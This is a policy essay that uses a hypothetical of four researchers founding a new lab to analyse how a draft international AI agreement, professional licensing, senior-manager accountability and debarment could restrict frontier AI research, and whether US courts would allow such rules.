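If the agreement were in force when the four resigned in January 2027, their planned training run of 10^26 operations would be a hundred times the limit, and no monitored data centre could lawfully run it. They could still start a company that used existing models to find new drugs.

The research ban would matter most in the nine months before that run, when no current American law on frontier developers applies to the founders. Experiments to improve general training methods would be illegal from the first day. Employment checks would show that four people on the list had left together, and officials could ask what they were planning. But if the founders lied and tested their ideas on eight H100s in a rented office, the agency would probably find out only if one of them talked.

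If the founders moved to a country outside the agreement, members could not send interviewers or auditors to their company. Members could still stop their own investors from funding it and their data centres from renting it chips, and they would refuse to sell AI chips to anyone in that country. This pressure might be enough if the founders had not yet raised their $2 billion, but it would be much weaker if a government with its own large cluster had invited them.

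Scher and colleagues expect few countries to stay outside the treaty, because they think a coalition led by the United States and China would attract nearly every other state, partly by limiting AI chips to members. They may be right about most states, but researchers who want to found a new developer need only one country outside the treaty. Members can also withdraw. A departing state would have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment within 12 months, but it would keep its researchers.

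Article X could help here, because it also protects people who report other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. An engineer the founders had hired abroad could report the company and ask a member state for asylum. Members would then learn what was happening inside a laboratory they could not inspect.

Article XII allows members to sabotage or attack the chips and buildings a project depends on, normally after trying milder measures such as sanctions and visa bans. Its examples include no action against researchers themselves, but the list is open-ended. The commentary cites as a precedent Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran's nuclear facilities, part of a campaign in which Israel also killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. An agreement that required governments to identify researchers by name should state that members may not target them.

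### Duties that come with a job

Governments are not close to signing such an agreement. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes a gradual route in which the United States and China would first track chips and research at home, then exchange information about their most powerful systems, and only later negotiate limits. Rules for people in particular jobs could start in the early stages, because a single country could adopt them as part of a licensing system for developers.

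In the United States, only a person with an individual licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may operate the controls of a nuclear power reactor. Applicants take a written exam, a practical test and a medical check. The licence is for a particular plant and expires after six years, or earlier if the holder leaves the job. The plant must tell the Commission within 30 days of the departure.

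An AI regulator could require similar licences for the few people who can start a very large training run, copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards. Their employers would report each departure, perhaps within a week because AI develops faster than nuclear power. If four licence holders left the same company in one month, the regulator could call them and ask what they planned to do next. This would require far less surveillance than tracking everyone who has ever worked on a restricted topic.

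A physicist can study reactor design without an operator's licence, and AI licensing would similarly leave some research uncovered. The founders could spend nine months developing methods without a licence, but they would need new licences before their first large run in October 2027, even though their company had no revenue.

Britain introduced a new regime for senior bankers in 2016, after regulators had struggled to hold individuals responsible for failures in the financial crisis. A bank must get a regulator's approval before someone takes a listed senior job, and a written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank must report a senior manager's departure, normally within seven business days, and a new employer must ask for references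 covering the past six years.

Managers remain accountable for what they did in a job after they leave it. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, fined Carlos Abarca £81,620. He had been chief information officer of the bank TSB in 2018, when a botched move to a new computer system locked many customers out of their accounts. The fine came five years after the failure, which would be a very long time in AI.

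In an AI version, one named executive might be responsible for protecting unpublished methods and another for safety testing. Someone at the old employer would then be responsible for knowing what the founders had access to. The new company would need approved managers before it could train a large model, just as a new bank, however small, needs permission before it opens. The founders' references would need careful handling, though, because they would come from a company the founders now compete with.

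British banks have found the regime burdensome, and in July 2025 the Bank of England began reviewing the part it oversees with *CP18/25*. An AI regulator could limit the burden by requiring approval for only a few posts at each developer.

In 1992, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to debar people from the drug industry, after generic drug makers had bribed FDA staff. Under the U.S. Code's *Debarment, temporary denial of approval, and suspension*, the FDA must debar anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with developing a drug or getting it approved. It can also debar people for some lesser offences. For instance, the FDA's *Hassan Tahsildar; Denial of Hearing; Final Debarment Order* imposed a two-year ban after a misdemeanour conviction over mislabelled drugs.

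A debarred person may not provide services "in any capacity" to a company that has an approved drug or has applied for approval. Under *21 U.S.C. § 335b Civil Penalties*, a company that knowingly hires a debarred chemist can be fined, and so can the chemist. Companies must also certify in their applications that they have not used a debarred person's services. Every lawful employer therefore has a reason to check the list of debarred people, so the regulator does not need to track where each of them works.

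The four founders have broken no law, so ordinary debarment would not affect them. A legislature could adapt debarment by making it an offence to knowingly work for an unlicensed developer that had started or planned a training run above 10^26 operations. The offence should cover technical and managerial work but not cleaning or bookkeeping. If the founders stayed in California and did not apply for a licence, they would have trouble hiring anyone for the run. An engineer who joined during the first nine months would not commit the offence unless the company already planned a large run, and it would be hard to prove that it did.

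| Design | If the founders stay in a member state | If they move outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on research | Small experiments are illegal at once, but hard to detect | Members can cut off money and chips but cannot inspect |
| Operator licences | Regulator hears of the resignations; founders need new licences before a large run | Regulator hears of the resignations, but the licences have no force abroad |
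| Approved managers | Company needs approved managers before a large run | No control over the new company |
| Debarment after an offence | No effect, since they have committed none | No effect |
| Ban on working for unlicensed developers | Company must get a licence or struggle to hire | Workers could lose access to jobs in member states |

The last entry in the table depends on members honouring one another's lists. If the founders trained a frontier model in a country outside the agreement, every member could bar its licensed developers from employing them or their engineers. The bar would apply regardless of nationality, so it would affect the Chinese founder as much as the two Americans. Members could enforce it without arresting anyone, and a public staff page could be enough evidence.

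The ban would deter a 28-year-old engineer who hoped to work in London or San Francisco more than a founder who owned a quarter of the company. A permanent ban could also backfire, because someone who can never work at home again has a strong reason to stay abroad. A ban of three or four years, with an earlier end for anyone who left the company and told officials what it was doing, would give people a reason to return. Each person on the list would also need a right of appeal, because a government could otherwise list researchers merely for criticising it.

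### Would American courts allow it?

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat a law that classified AI research. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects academic research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. If the government barred a researcher from publishing classified results, a court would treat the order as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it takes place. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the speech would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. Signing a treaty would not change this, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights.

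The closest precedent is from 1979, when a federal court in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule. The judge knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but as Mark and Scher point out, nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and a court might be unwilling to silence researchers over a speculative danger.

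Licences would be easier to defend than the draft agreement's bans on teaching and publishing, which would be its hardest parts to enforce in the United States. Mark and Scher think courts would probably let the government require approval before a developer released a model, if the law set clear standards, required quick decisions, allowed an appeal to a court and made the government justify a refusal. Courts would probably also uphold a licence requirement for starting a large training run, because it would limit what a person did with thousands of chips, not what they wrote.

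Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that AI improves through both computing power and better methods, so governments cannot stop it by limiting only one. That is a good argument for restricting research if the goal is to halt progress for decades, but a weaker one if the goal is to make sure that frontier developers test their models, because the licensing rules could do that without a ban.

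A ban could also slow the safety research that might make the ban unnecessary, because people who study dangerous behaviour in AI often need capable models. The draft lets its technical body approve larger training runs for safety evaluations, but either the United States or China could veto an exception.

Scher and colleagues respond to the fear that the agreement would help authoritarian governments by arguing that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Readers who doubt that anyone will build one soon have no reason to find this persuasive. Those who accept it would still want to know what stops a member government from using the interviews to intimidate its critics this year.

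### Where does restricted research begin?

An earlier version of the draft restricted any method that would improve frontier models or make AI more efficient, as well as all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning (If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*). The November 2025 version covers only methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing power required. This leaves far more harmless research unrestricted, but it is harder to apply. Ten separate improvements that each cut the computing power needed for training by 10% would together cut it by about two thirds, although none of them is dramatic. Researchers also may not know how large an improvement is until they run the experiment.

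Scher acknowledged in a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that harmless AI work is difficult to tell from dangerous work. To address this, the draft lets the Research Controls division answer researchers' questions and revise the categories as the field changes. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move the boundary with immediate effect for 30 days.

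That flexibility suits regulators better than defendants, because a project that was lawful when it started could become a crime days later. Scher's later proposal that researchers in high-risk fields register their plans in advance would help, provided nobody could be punished for work the agency had approved. The draft already has a clearer rule for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, where developers may use only techniques on a published list. No such list exists for small experiments, which the founders would be running in their first months.

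### When AI systems do the research

All these rules assume that important research needs skilled people. Once AI models can do most of the work, the person running a secret project might have no record in the field, and interviews with known researchers would reveal nothing. Scher suggests stopping such models from spreading, checking what people ask AI systems to do, and allowing only approved models to run on monitored chips. These measures would do little about a model already running on hidden chips.

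Personal licences have a related problem. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that a professional licence certifies a person's judgement, and that it is no longer clear what the licence means when a machine made the judgement. British regulators already face a version of this. Members of Parliament have asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of 2026 what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

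One remedy in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* is to make licence holders strictly liable for any AI-produced work they sign. Applied to AI research, this rule could make the person who authorised the use of a large cluster liable for whatever the AI agents on it did, even if that person didn't understand the experiments. If the four founders handed their research to a thousand AI agents, one of them would still have to authorise the use of the chips and accept that liability.
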